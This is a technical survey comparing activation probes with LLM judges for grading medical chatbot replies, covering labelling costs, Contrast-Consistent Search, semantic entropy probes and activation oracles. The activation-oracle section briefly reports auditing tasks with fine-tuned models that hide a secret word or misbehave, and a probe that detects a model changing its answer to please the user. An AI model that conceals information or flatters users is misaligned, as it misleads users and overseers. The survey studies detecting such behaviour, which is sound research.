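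All of the test sets were balanced, and filtering had removed the examples that GPT-4o found ambiguous or on which judges disagreed. Balance alone doesn't affect AUROC, but removing borderline cases raises it, because a probe is most likely to misrank them. A clinic's replies would include such cases. The curves also measure only how well a probe ranks conversations, so setting a strict threshold would take several hundred labels beyond those the curves count.

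## Comparisons of probes with LLM judges

An LLM judge needs only a written instruction to start grading, whereas a supervised probe first needs labels. To justify replacing the judge, a probe must grade sufficiently better or save enough in running costs to make up for the cost of those labels. Not all published comparisons test this. Some compare a probe with a prompt to its own reader model, others with a larger model, and the labels may come from people or from another LLM.

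### The same model, prompted or probed

Maiya and colleagues compared prompts and probes at choosing the better of two texts. They used 15 models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters and six main datasets. In three of these (NEWSROOM, SummEval and HANNA), people had rated news summaries or short stories for qualities such as coherence. The other three (ROCStories, MC-TACO and CaTeRS) test common sense, for instance by asking which ending fits a story. They completed each comparison once with "Choice 1" as the better text and once with "Choice 2", and recorded the final token's activations in the last layer each time. The probe's input d is the difference between the two sets of activations, centred as described earlier.

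The supervised probe applies logistic regression to d. The label-free probe uses the first principal component, which is the direction v of length 1 that maximises

(1/N) Σ (v·dᵢ)²

over the N comparisons. The probe picks one choice when v·d is positive and the other when it is negative. Even when v follows the model's own preference, −v gives exactly the same variance, so the component doesn't reveal which sign means "Choice 1". Maiya and colleagues don't say how they settled this. A few labels are enough. If the probe is 75% accurate with the right sign, a majority vote over nine labelled comparisons finds that sign about 95% of the time.

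For the prompted baseline, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the texts. This takes two passes through the model, the same as the contrast pair, so the probes saved no computation. But the label-free probe was more accurate than prompting for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did better still on held-out examples from the same dataset. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers compared by people, both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8 against the majority vote of the human judges, who agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

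Supervised probes also beat fine-tuning on the same 5,000 examples. Maiya and colleagues tested this on three Gemma 2 models, fine-tuning either all the weights or a small added set. The fine-tuned models did poorly on text quality but came much closer to the probes on common sense. The researchers made only one pass over the data and expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful. They didn't vary the number of examples, so the result doesn't establish which method is better with 200 examples.

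At $8 a label, 5,000 examples would cost $40,000. Pairs can cost less when they are built from individual ratings, because ten rated summaries of one article yield 45 pairs. However, reusing summaries this way can overstate a probe's performance. If researchers split the pairs at random, as Maiya and colleagues appear to have done, the same summary can appear in both the training and test sets.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* makes a similar comparison using labels from an LLM. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including logic, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers trained probes on the activations of four small reader models to predict these scores. They compressed each vector to 50 numbers, added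 a few summary statistics, and tried several layers and types of classifier.

With Qwen3-1.7B as the reader, probes that predicted whether a score was at least 4 had an average F1 of 0.81 over the 15 combinations of dataset and aspect. Prompting the same model gave 0.52. For predicting the exact score, the averages were 0.53 with probes and 0.18 with prompting.

The prompted model was a weak baseline. The researchers balanced each dataset so that all five scores were equally common, so 60% of the answers counted as low quality. Calling every answer low quality would give a weighted F1 of 0.45, not far below the prompted Qwen3-1.7B. Guessing the exact score at random would be right 20% of the time. The largest evaluator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sometimes did far better when prompted. Prompting it scored 0.87 on judging how informative the MATH answers were, compared with 0.88 for its probe.

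The size of a balanced dataset also understates how many answers had to be labelled. DeepSeek-V3 scored 7,513 GSM8K answers for fluency, but only 17 received a score of 1, so the researchers kept just 17 answers at each level. That left 68 answers for training and 17 for testing, where a single answer changes accuracy by 6 percentage points. The largest test set in the main experiments had only 142 answers. Producing the 85-answer fluency dataset with physicians instead of DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $60,000.

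### Better ways to read a judge's answer

Some of a prompted judge's weakness comes from how it reports its score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the same responses ten times each, with some randomness in the output. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80% of the time. Ties were also common. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B agreed with GPT-4's preference in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in another 42.5%.

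Two remedies need no training. A developer can ask for a score but read the model's probability p(n) for each possible score n, then calculate

weighted score = Σ n × p(n)

or can ask whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes". Neither depends on which token the model happens to pick, and both rarely produce ties. Girrbach and colleagues compared them with probes trained on activations at the point where the judge is about to give its rating.

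The researchers trained one set of probes on pairs of responses that GPT-4 had ranked. For another set, they labelled all responses from a group of strong models as good and all responses from a group of weak models as bad, without judging each response individually. The table gives average accuracy over ten sets of preference pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT-4, with ties in the written scores broken at random.

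| Judge | Written score | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe, GPT-4 labels | Probe, strong or weak author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

For Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, the better of the two untrained methods did as well as a trained probe. Much of the probe's advantage over a written score therefore requires access to the model's probabilities but no training labels. However, the better method differs between the two models, and the weighted score is much worse than the written one for Qwen3 14B. A developer would need some labelled pairs to find out which method is better for a given model.

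Prometheus is the clearest case for using a probe. Its developers had fine-tuned it to grade in a particular format, and it didn't follow the prompts for the other two methods. Its activations still contained enough information for a probe to improve on its written scores.

The probes did less well at rating responses one at a time. Phi-4's written and weighted scores both had an average correlation of 0.59 with the reference ratings, while its probes reached 0.46 to 0.47. Training on only "good" and "bad" labels probably pushes a probe's outputs towards the two extremes, which helps to separate the two responses in a pair but loses the difference between a 3 and a 4. A clinic that wants scores on a scale would need training data labelled on a scale.

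The near-identical results for the two kinds of training label suggest that GPT-4's rankings added little information beyond which model wrote a response. The rankings helped more in a harder test, where Girrbach and colleagues used probes to rank responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the order with GPT-5-Mini's ranking. For Phi-4, the rank correlation was 0.43 with GPT-4 labels and 0.33 with strong-or-weak labels, and the gap for Qwen3 14B was similar. The researchers suggest that the GPT-4 probes benefited from training on prompts from the same collection as the test. But the strong and weak models had also answered prompts from that collection, so the gap seems more likely to come from the responses or the labels.

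Girrbach and colleagues also considered votes by users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, but found the signal too weak to be useful. Human labels aren't automatically better than an LLM's, and a casual vote between two chatbots is very different from a physician's check for medical errors.

### A new task for the same probe

A prompted judge can be used on a new task by changing its instruction. To see whether probes transfer as easily, Maiya and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each of their six main datasets and tested them on the other five. The table shows the F1 scores averaged over the five test sets.

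| Trained on | Supervised probe | Label-free probe |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| SummEval | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| HANNA | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| ROCStories | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MC-TACO | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CaTeRS | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The label-free probe did better than the supervised one in 22 of the 30 transfers, tied in three and did worse in five. For example, when both probes were built from CaTeRS data and tested on NEWSROOM, the supervised probe had an F1 of 0.64 and the label-free probe 0.77. Labels that helped on their own dataset usually made the probe worse on others, as several of the earlier transfer experiments would suggest.

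All eight exceptions involve supervised probes trained on ROCStories or MC-TACO. On those two datasets the label-free probe scored at least 0.95, so the labels almost always matched the model's existing preference. A probe fitted to such labels may learn little beyond that preference. Labels for coherence or event order matched the preference less well, which left the supervised probe more to learn about the particular dataset.

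The label-free probe seems to find much the same direction whichever dataset it is fitted on. Its F1 on NEWSROOM was 0.77 for each of the other five datasets, and most pairs of label-free directions had a cosine above 0.7 once their signs were aligned. The probe therefore reads out the model's existing judgment and can't correct the model on a medical question that the model gets wrong.

A developer can fit a label-free probe on unlabelled texts from the new domain, so there is no need to reuse one from another domain. Maiya and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the best choice is a supervised probe trained on thousands of in-domain labels, followed by a label-free probe, and then a supervised probe from another task.

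Transfer was much worse in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B probes on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, or the reverse, the average F1 for classifying answers as high or low quality fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Labelling every answer low quality would give 0.45. These figures contradict the paper's description of the results as comparable to the in-domain ones. Both datasets contain mathematics problems, and the same models wrote and scored the answers, so even a modest change of material made the probes perform much worse. DeepSeek-V3 had graded both datasets without retraining.

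Probes can lose less accuracy than prompting when the data change in some ways. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on ordinary comparisons from LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell if a response follows instructions, and tested them on comparisons designed to mislead a judge. Both methods became less accurate, but the probes' accuracy fell less than prompting's on all but one of the misleading subsets.

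### Probes that predict a judge's mistakes

A probe can also assist a judge by estimating how likely each verdict is to be right. The user can then accept the confident verdicts and send the others to a person. Radharapu and colleagues trained such probes on 4,000 labelled verdicts. Half of the labels came from benchmarks with objectively correct answers, and half came from human preferences. Each judge wrote out its reasoning, including any doubts, before the probe read the activations of its last token. They trained the probes to minimise the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one).

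The aim was calibration, which means that verdicts with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The researchers sorted the verdicts into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

The table compares the probes with each judge's stated confidence. The probes' training examples came only from the first two of the four datasets. Lower values are better.

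| Dataset | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, probe | Qwen 32B, stated | Qwen 32B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.028 |
| PPE Preference | 0.121 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

The probes also took less compute than the usual alternative of running a judge ten times and counting how often it gives the same verdict. But on RewardBench they did worse than asking the judge how confident it was. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative there, since RewardBench was easy for the judges and the probes underestimated the judges' accuracy. Llama 70B was right on 89% of RewardBench and only 64% of JudgeBench. This resembles the threshold problem described earlier, and a modest number of RewardBench labels might have been enough to shift the probabilities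 upwards.

A well-calibrated probe may still be unable to pick out the wrong verdicts. If a judge is right 64% of the time, a probe that assigns 64% to every verdict is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to review. On JudgeBench, the probe for Llama 70B had an AUROC of 0.58 for separating right from wrong verdicts, the same as the judge's stated confidence. For Qwen 32B, the probe scored 0.71 and stated confidence 0.69. Across all seven judges, the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.71. A clinic that sent only the lowest-confidence verdicts to physicians would therefore miss many of the judge's mistakes.

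Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work where nobody can supply ground-truth verdicts. They add that a retrained judge may need a new probe, because its activations could change.

### Who can supply the labels

These studies point to a dilemma in replacing an LLM judge with a probe. If an LLM can label the domain well, training labels are cheap, but the LLM could also do the grading itself, and the probe mostly copies its judgements at a lower running cost. A probe for a domain that only experts can label still needs the expert labels that make evaluation expensive.

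The first half of the argument holds up fairly well, since 5,000 labels for short texts would cost $5 at the GPT-5.2 price of $0.001 per label given earlier. But a probe trained on those labels learns to match the LLM's judgments, which may be wrong. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* treats DeepSeek-V3's scores as correct based on earlier research on LLM judges, so an F1 of 0.81 measures how well the probe matches DeepSeek-V3.

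A probe trained to imitate an LLM judge can add its own errors to the judge's. Suppose a judge agrees with physicians on 90% of replies and a probe agrees with the judge on 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the probe agrees with physicians on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Depending on how the mistakes overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

The upper end of that range is possible because a probe can outperform the judge whose scores it was trained on. Girrbach and colleagues found that a judge can give the same response different scores from one run to the next. Training a probe on many of the judge's scores averages out some of this noise, but not the judge's consistent mistakes.

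A probe that copies an LLM judge is good enough for some purposes. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* used probes to choose training examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting models performed about as well as those trained on examples chosen by DeepSeek-V3, and both did better than models trained on randomly selected examples. Choosing training data requires only a rough ranking, and a few bad examples do little harm.

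A judge also needs expert labels, which weakens the second half of the argument. An LLM can grade medical replies without labels, but the clinic can't know how often it is right until physicians have graded some of the same replies. The statistics of testing are the same for both methods, so the earlier figure of about 300 correct replies for a 1% limit on false alarms also applies to an LLM. Choosing between prompts, or between a written and a weighted score, takes labels too.

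The extra cost of a probe is therefore its training set. For the clinic with five kinds of reply, the earlier estimate was 210 to 520 training examples. Adding 300 test labels brings the total for a probe to 510 to 820, compared with 300 for a judge. At $8 per label, the difference is about $1,700 to $4,200. This assumes that medical correctness is as easy to learn as the concepts used for the earlier estimate, and it leaves out the labels needed to choose the probe's layer. But for a clinic that already has to pay physicians to test a judge, using a probe instead may only double or triple the labelling bill.

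A clinic can also usually combine labels from an LLM judge and from experts. The judge may be reliable on whether a reply answers the patient's question but unreliable on drug interactions. The clinic could then train one probe on the judge's labels for answering the question and another on physicians' labels for drug interactions, and test both against physicians' labels. If the judge fails its first test outright, the clinic can train a probe on the physicians' labels from that test, but it will need new physicians' labels to test the probe.

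### When an LLM is the better classifier

Joshua Engels, who worked on the Gemini probes and on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, thinks an LLM is usually the better classifier. Maiya and colleagues offer the strongest evidence against this view. Within a model family, their label-free probe on a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger one. However, their prompts required an immediate choice, so they did not test an LLM that reasons before it answers, which would be harder to beat. They also expect the gap to narrow as models get better at following instructions.

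On Girrbach and colleagues' ten sets of preference pairs, the best probe on Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) had an average accuracy of 0.80. Selene-1, a 70-billion-parameter judge, did slightly worse than the probe with written scores (0.78) but slightly better with weighted ones (0.82). A developer who can afford to run the larger model would therefore gain little from training a probe on the smaller one.

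The case for a probe is stronger when the developer can't afford to run a large judge on every item, or when the probe can use activations that the model already computed while writing the text. It is also stronger when the available model has useful activations but gives poor written answers, as Prometheus did. Plenty of in-domain labels can make a probe the better choice too, as they did for McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe, although a developer could also use those labels to improve the judge.

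## Experiments with probes trained without correctness labels

Researchers have found several ways to avoid grading a probe's training examples. Contrast-Consistent Search replaces the grades with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Semantic entropy probes learn to predict how much a model's answers to a repeated question vary, on the theory that a model that keeps changing its answer is probably guessing. An activation oracle is a language model trained once to answer questions about activations, so a user can write a question instead of collecting labels.

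### A rule of logic in place of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Like the principal-component probe for preferences, it starts from centred contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe then gives the two halves of a pair the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

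[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. The second term isn't enough alone, because a probe could assign 0 to both halves. With both terms, a pair scored (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, a pair scored (0, 0) has a loss of 1, and only (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no loss.

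Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, it classified 71.2% of examples correctly. Comparing the model's probabilities for the two answers gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%, about 12 percentage points more than CCS. Classifying by the first principal component, which doesn't use the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, gave 70.1%, so most of the performance came from the contrast pairs rather than the loss.

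The loss is the same for (1, 0) as for (0, 1), so CCS, like the principal component, leaves the sign undetermined. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with whichever sign gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires test labels. They also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so "A and B" is false, and the group the probe puts it in should be the false one. They present this method as possible in principle, and it works only if the model also represents the truth of compound statements.

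CCS was meant to find correct answers from a model's activations even when its output is wrong. One experiment put a series of absurd answers before each question. For the model UnifiedQA, accuracy from the output probabilities fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, a series of correct answers had a similar effect on the outputs, so the drop may have been caused by the unusual prompt rather than by the model imitating false answers.

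### Features other than knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because h is always 0 or 1. A probe for word count can therefore satisfy the rule as well as a probe for truth. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe can represent it or that training will find it. The researchers ran experiments to see what training does find.

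Researchers had Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model, read film reviews followed by the claim that the review was positive or negative. On ordinary prompts, CCS, the principal component and a clustering method all identified the sentiment well. They then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The principal component and the clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights.

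Although both halves of a contrast pair ended in the same word, taking the difference between them did not remove all of the word's effect, presumably because the word also changed how the model represented "positive" and "negative".

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice, whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text to be classified, but earlier examples showed that she always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS runs reproduced her wrong answers on companies while classifying other topics well. The other label-free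 methods mostly stayed accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the film-review experiment may have detected whether the word "positive" appeared twice in the prompt, rather than what Alice believed. In either case, the probes would not be measuring correctness. Patients often tell a chatbot what they think is wrong with them, so a clinic's label-free probe might separate replies that agree with the patient from replies that don't.

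Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. The activations still contained the right answer, and training with labels fitted the probe to it.

### Repairs and later tests of CCS

Several later papers modify CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adjusts the activations before fitting the probe, because the most prominent remaining difference within the pairs may not be knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) turns the search for consistent directions into a linear problem with a direct solution. This should avoid the differences between random starts that Farquhar and colleagues saw, but someone still has to decide which of the consistent directions represents truth.

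*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) ran a broader test of CCS and other label-free methods, using datasets in which another feature was more prominent than truth, one class was much more common than the other, or some questions had no well-defined answer. No method was reliable under any of these conditions. Even this test relied on labels to choose which layer to probe, since it used the layer where CCS had performed best on an unmodified dataset.

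Uneven classes would be a problem for the clinic, where 10% of replies contain an error. Suppose that an error moves the difference d by +1 along some direction and a correct reply moves it by −1. With a share q of errors, the variance along this direction is

4q(1 − q)

which is 1 when half the replies are wrong but 0.36 when 10% are. A feature that splits the replies evenly, such as agreement with the patient, would then dominate the principal component even if its effect on the activations were only two thirds as large. Subtracting the average also moves the erroneous replies to +1.8 and the correct ones to −0.2, so most of the correct replies sit right beside the usual cut-off at zero.

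The clinic may also care about something that is not salient to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a related method, in which a model generates its own training labels. One test used pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, as the researchers had expected. A label-free probe could also miss a clinic's own rule about when to refer a patient to a specialist.

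CCS has performed poorly on current models. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues found that its average AUROC on question answering was between 0.54 and 0.62 for four models, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for SAPLMA, the probe trained on correctness labels. Even the CCS figures may be too high, because the researchers may have used labels to choose the direction of each score. The benchmark's main results contain more than 500 AUROCs, many of them close to 0.5 but none below it, although a few should have fallen below it by chance.

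### Disagreement among sampled answers

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, who also led the critique of CCS, introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Suppose that a patient asks how many days to take an antibiotic:

1. The clinic samples ten answers from the chatbot, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. A second language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Five days" and "Take it for five days" go together. Say that seven answers mean five days, two mean seven days and one means ten days.
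3. The clinic calculates the entropy of the group sizes, where c is the number of answers in a group and N is the total:

H = −Σ (c/N) ln(c/N) = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

The entropy H ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ. Entropy over the exact wording would be less informative, because two phrasings of the same answer would count as a disagreement.

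Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reached the same detection quality with 59% of the samples by using a better estimate of the entropy and drawing more samples for harder questions. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict the entropy from a single answer. They sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated the entropy and split the questions into a high group and a low group. Then they fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations for one separately generated answer per question. This method needs no correctness labels, so any set of suitable questions will do.

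The probe's output changed with the model's uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell sharply, although its training data contained no questions with passages. A similar probe could predict the entropy from the question alone, before the model had written anything, though slightly less well.

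To find out whether entropy also predicts errors, the researchers compared the entropy probes with probes trained on correctness labels, using four question-answering datasets and five models. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds performed about equally, with average differences of at most 0.03 AUROC in either direction. On datasets that neither probe had trained on, the entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher. The entropy probes didn't perform as well as the sampling methods they were meant to replace.

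Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict from activations than correctness, because uncertainty is a property of the model itself while correctness depends on outside facts. A probe trained on correctness may also learn which subjects the model is good at, which is of little use on a new dataset. But entropy probes can learn shortcuts too. BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, has many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different answers. A probe can predict the entropy there quite well just by recognising these questions.

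Li and colleagues later tested both kinds of probe on newer models. The table gives average AUROC on question answering.

| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy (5 samples) | Semantic entropy probe | Probe with correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

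The entropy probe was as good as the probe trained with labels on Llama-3.1-8B but far behind it on two of the other models, where even perplexity did better than the entropy probe. Across eight kinds of task and four models, the probe trained with labels was ahead in 26 of 32 comparisons. These results don't contradict the entropy probe's advantage on new datasets, which Kossen and colleagues found, because the benchmark didn't test the probes on new datasets.

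The entropy probe usually beat the semantic entropy it was trained to predict, which is surprising because Kossen and colleagues found the opposite. Semantic entropy computed from five samples can take only seven values, so many answers are tied. A probe trained on hundreds of these rough values could average out some of the noise. The gap of 0.18 on Llama-3.1-8B seems large for that explanation alone, and the benchmark's implementation of semantic entropy may also have contributed.

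### Errors that the model repeats

A chatbot that has learned an outdated dose may give it in all ten sampled answers. The semantic entropy is then 0, the same as if all ten answers were correct. Ciosek and colleagues therefore describe semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, in which a model adds false details at random, rather than hallucinations in general.

How well entropy can detect errors depends on how many of the errors are consistent. Suppose 100 of the clinic's 1,000 replies contain an error, and the chatbot would repeat 60 of those errors every time. A cut-off on entropy can catch at most the other 40, because any cut-off low enough to flag the 60 would flag every reply. If it catches all 40 and also flags 10% of the correct replies, its AUROC is (0.4 + 0.9)/2, or 0.65. More unlabelled questions won't raise this figure. A probe that predicts entropy perfectly has the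 same limit, and it misses the errors that every patient with the same question will receive.

Semantic entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. If a patient asks what might cause a headache, ten good answers could name ten different causes. The problem gets worse with longer answers. The longer answers in Kossen and colleagues' experiments averaged about 100 characters, which is short enough that two answers can easily mean the same thing. Two full-length replies from the clinic's chatbot would almost always differ in some detail, so nearly all of them would have an entropy close to 2.30. The clinic would have to split its replies into single claims before measuring entropy.

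### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more general approach. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model under study to accept activations as part of its prompt. They insert placeholder tokens, add one recorded vector to the copy's activations at each token, and train the copy to answer questions about those vectors in ordinary language. In a post about the work, Anthropic says it hopes such an oracle will serve as a probe "on demand", which a user could apply to a new property by describing it.

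The oracles' training data have three parts. Some examples are questions about hidden instructions given to the model, such as to act like a pirate. Others come from seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions, so the oracles do depend on existing labels. In most examples, the oracle predicts the text before or after the token that an activation came from, which requires no labels. The full set has about a million examples. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a later recipe with about 288,000 examples and activations from every layer.

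The researchers tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, each involving a model that had acquired something unusual through fine-tuning. In one, the model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever revealing it, and the oracle had to name the word. In another, the oracle had to work out that fine-tuning had made the model misbehave. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks, although their training had used activations only from the original models, before fine-tuning. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could get the model to reveal its secret.

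Anthropic also lists several weaknesses of oracles. An oracle is a capable language model, so it may work out an answer that the original model never represented, or make up a plausible one. It also takes much more compute to run than a linear probe, because it has to generate each answer as text.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a report by researchers in the MATS training programme for AI safety, tests the published oracles on a model's reasoning. An LLM judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. A typical one was that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which is hard to disprove for any mathematics problem. Others were clearly invented, such as the answer that the model was thinking about the number of eggs laid by two hens when it was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan.

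Correct answers were also hard to interpret. Because oracles learn to reconstruct nearby text, an oracle's description of uncertainty about modular arithmetic may only contain words recovered from the previous sentence. The researchers therefore built pairs of cases with identical text where they recorded the activations, but with a necessary fact missing from the original question in one case. The oracle gave both cases the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs. On politically censored topics, it did as well or better without activations, presumably because it had already learned the facts.

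The report also compares how well an oracle and a probe trained on labels detect when a model has changed its answer to please the user. The oracle's AUROC was at most 0.60 and the probe's was 0.77. This is weak evidence about which is better, because the researchers scored the probe on its own training data and used only 20 prompts.

Some results were more favourable. When given four explanations for why the model had changed course, the oracle chose the correct one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The oracle also detected when the researchers had pushed a model's activations slightly towards a pirate theme, before the change was visible in the model's writing. Fine-tuning may leave a similar constant trace, which could explain why oracles did so well on the original auditing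 tasks.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems by training on text the model had written, improving the conversational data, using more layers and changing how activations enter the oracle. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, but found the oracles considerably easier to use. Users still can't tell good answers from bad ones by how confident they sound. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answer carries no sign of certainty, and cites evidence that a language model's written confidence is almost no guide to whether its answer is right.

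### The labels each method still needs

By the earlier estimate, skipping the training labels would save the clinic about $1,700 to $4,200. It would still need labels for other purposes:

| Method | Fixing the sign | Setting a threshold | Cases for checking what it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Labels needed | Labels needed | Replies to patients whose stated belief is wrong |
| Semantic entropy probe | High entropy suggests an error | Labels needed | Errors that the chatbot repeats every time |
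| Activation oracle | The question fixes it | Labels needed | Similar texts with different correct answers |

Nine labels could be enough to determine the sign of a fairly accurate preference probe, but the clinic would need more because few of its replies contain errors. About 10 of 100 randomly chosen replies would contain errors. If the direction that CCS found has a true AUROC of 0.70, labelling all 100 would give the right sign about 98% of the time. If the true AUROC is 0.60, it would give the wrong sign about one time in six.

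Setting the threshold requires as many labels as for any other probe, about 300 correct replies for a 1% limit on false alarms. Kossen and colleagues' division into high and low entropy doesn't help, because it depends only on the distribution of entropies, not on how many of the flagged answers are wrong. The false-positive rate of an oracle's "yes" is also unknown.

A random test set may not reveal what a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only on cases in which the model gave the answer it had been told to give. Such probes can't distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, but they still pass tests on similar cases. Adding labelled examples in which the two answers differed, along with more training data, produced a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 on the main task.

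Twenty replies could be enough for the clinic to run this kind of check. Physicians would label replies that either agree with the patient and are medically wrong, or disagree and are medically right. A probe that tracks correctness with 80% accuracy would classify about 16 of them correctly, while one that tracks agreement with the same accuracy would classify about 4 correctly. The labels would cost about $160, but each such set tests only one rival explanation, which the clinic has to think of beforehand.

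## Experiments that get more from a small labelled set

A clinic that can afford physicians' labels for only a few hundred replies can have an LLM with a search engine label more, or use a probe trained on the physicians' labels to do so. It can also choose more carefully which replies the physicians read, or change the probe's input so that the probe learns more from each label. Researchers have tested all four methods, though mostly on tasks other than medical correctness.

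### Labels from an LLM with web search

To train probes that detect whether a name, date or citation is invented, Obeso and colleagues needed a label for each such phrase in answers of roughly one to two thousand tokens. They gave every answer to Claude 4 Sonnet, which could search the web. Claude picked out the phrases to check, looked for evidence and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted phrases with either of the last two labels as invented. Because Claude can hallucinate too, they discarded any phrase it listed that didn't appear in the answer.

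Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or about $15,400 for the 22,000 long answers in the training data. At the $8 assumed earlier for five minutes of a physician's time, labelling the same number of answers would cost $176,000. Five minutes is also too short to check every name and date in a long answer.

The researchers also tested Claude on 100 Wikipedia passages that an LLM had rephrased and seeded with 904 factual errors. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged phrases. Every error it missed was in a phrase it had not picked out for labelling. Missed errors count as correct text in training, and the researchers limited the effect by giving tokens in labelled phrases ten times the weight of other tokens. They warn that errors in real answers may be harder to find than errors in Wikipedia material.

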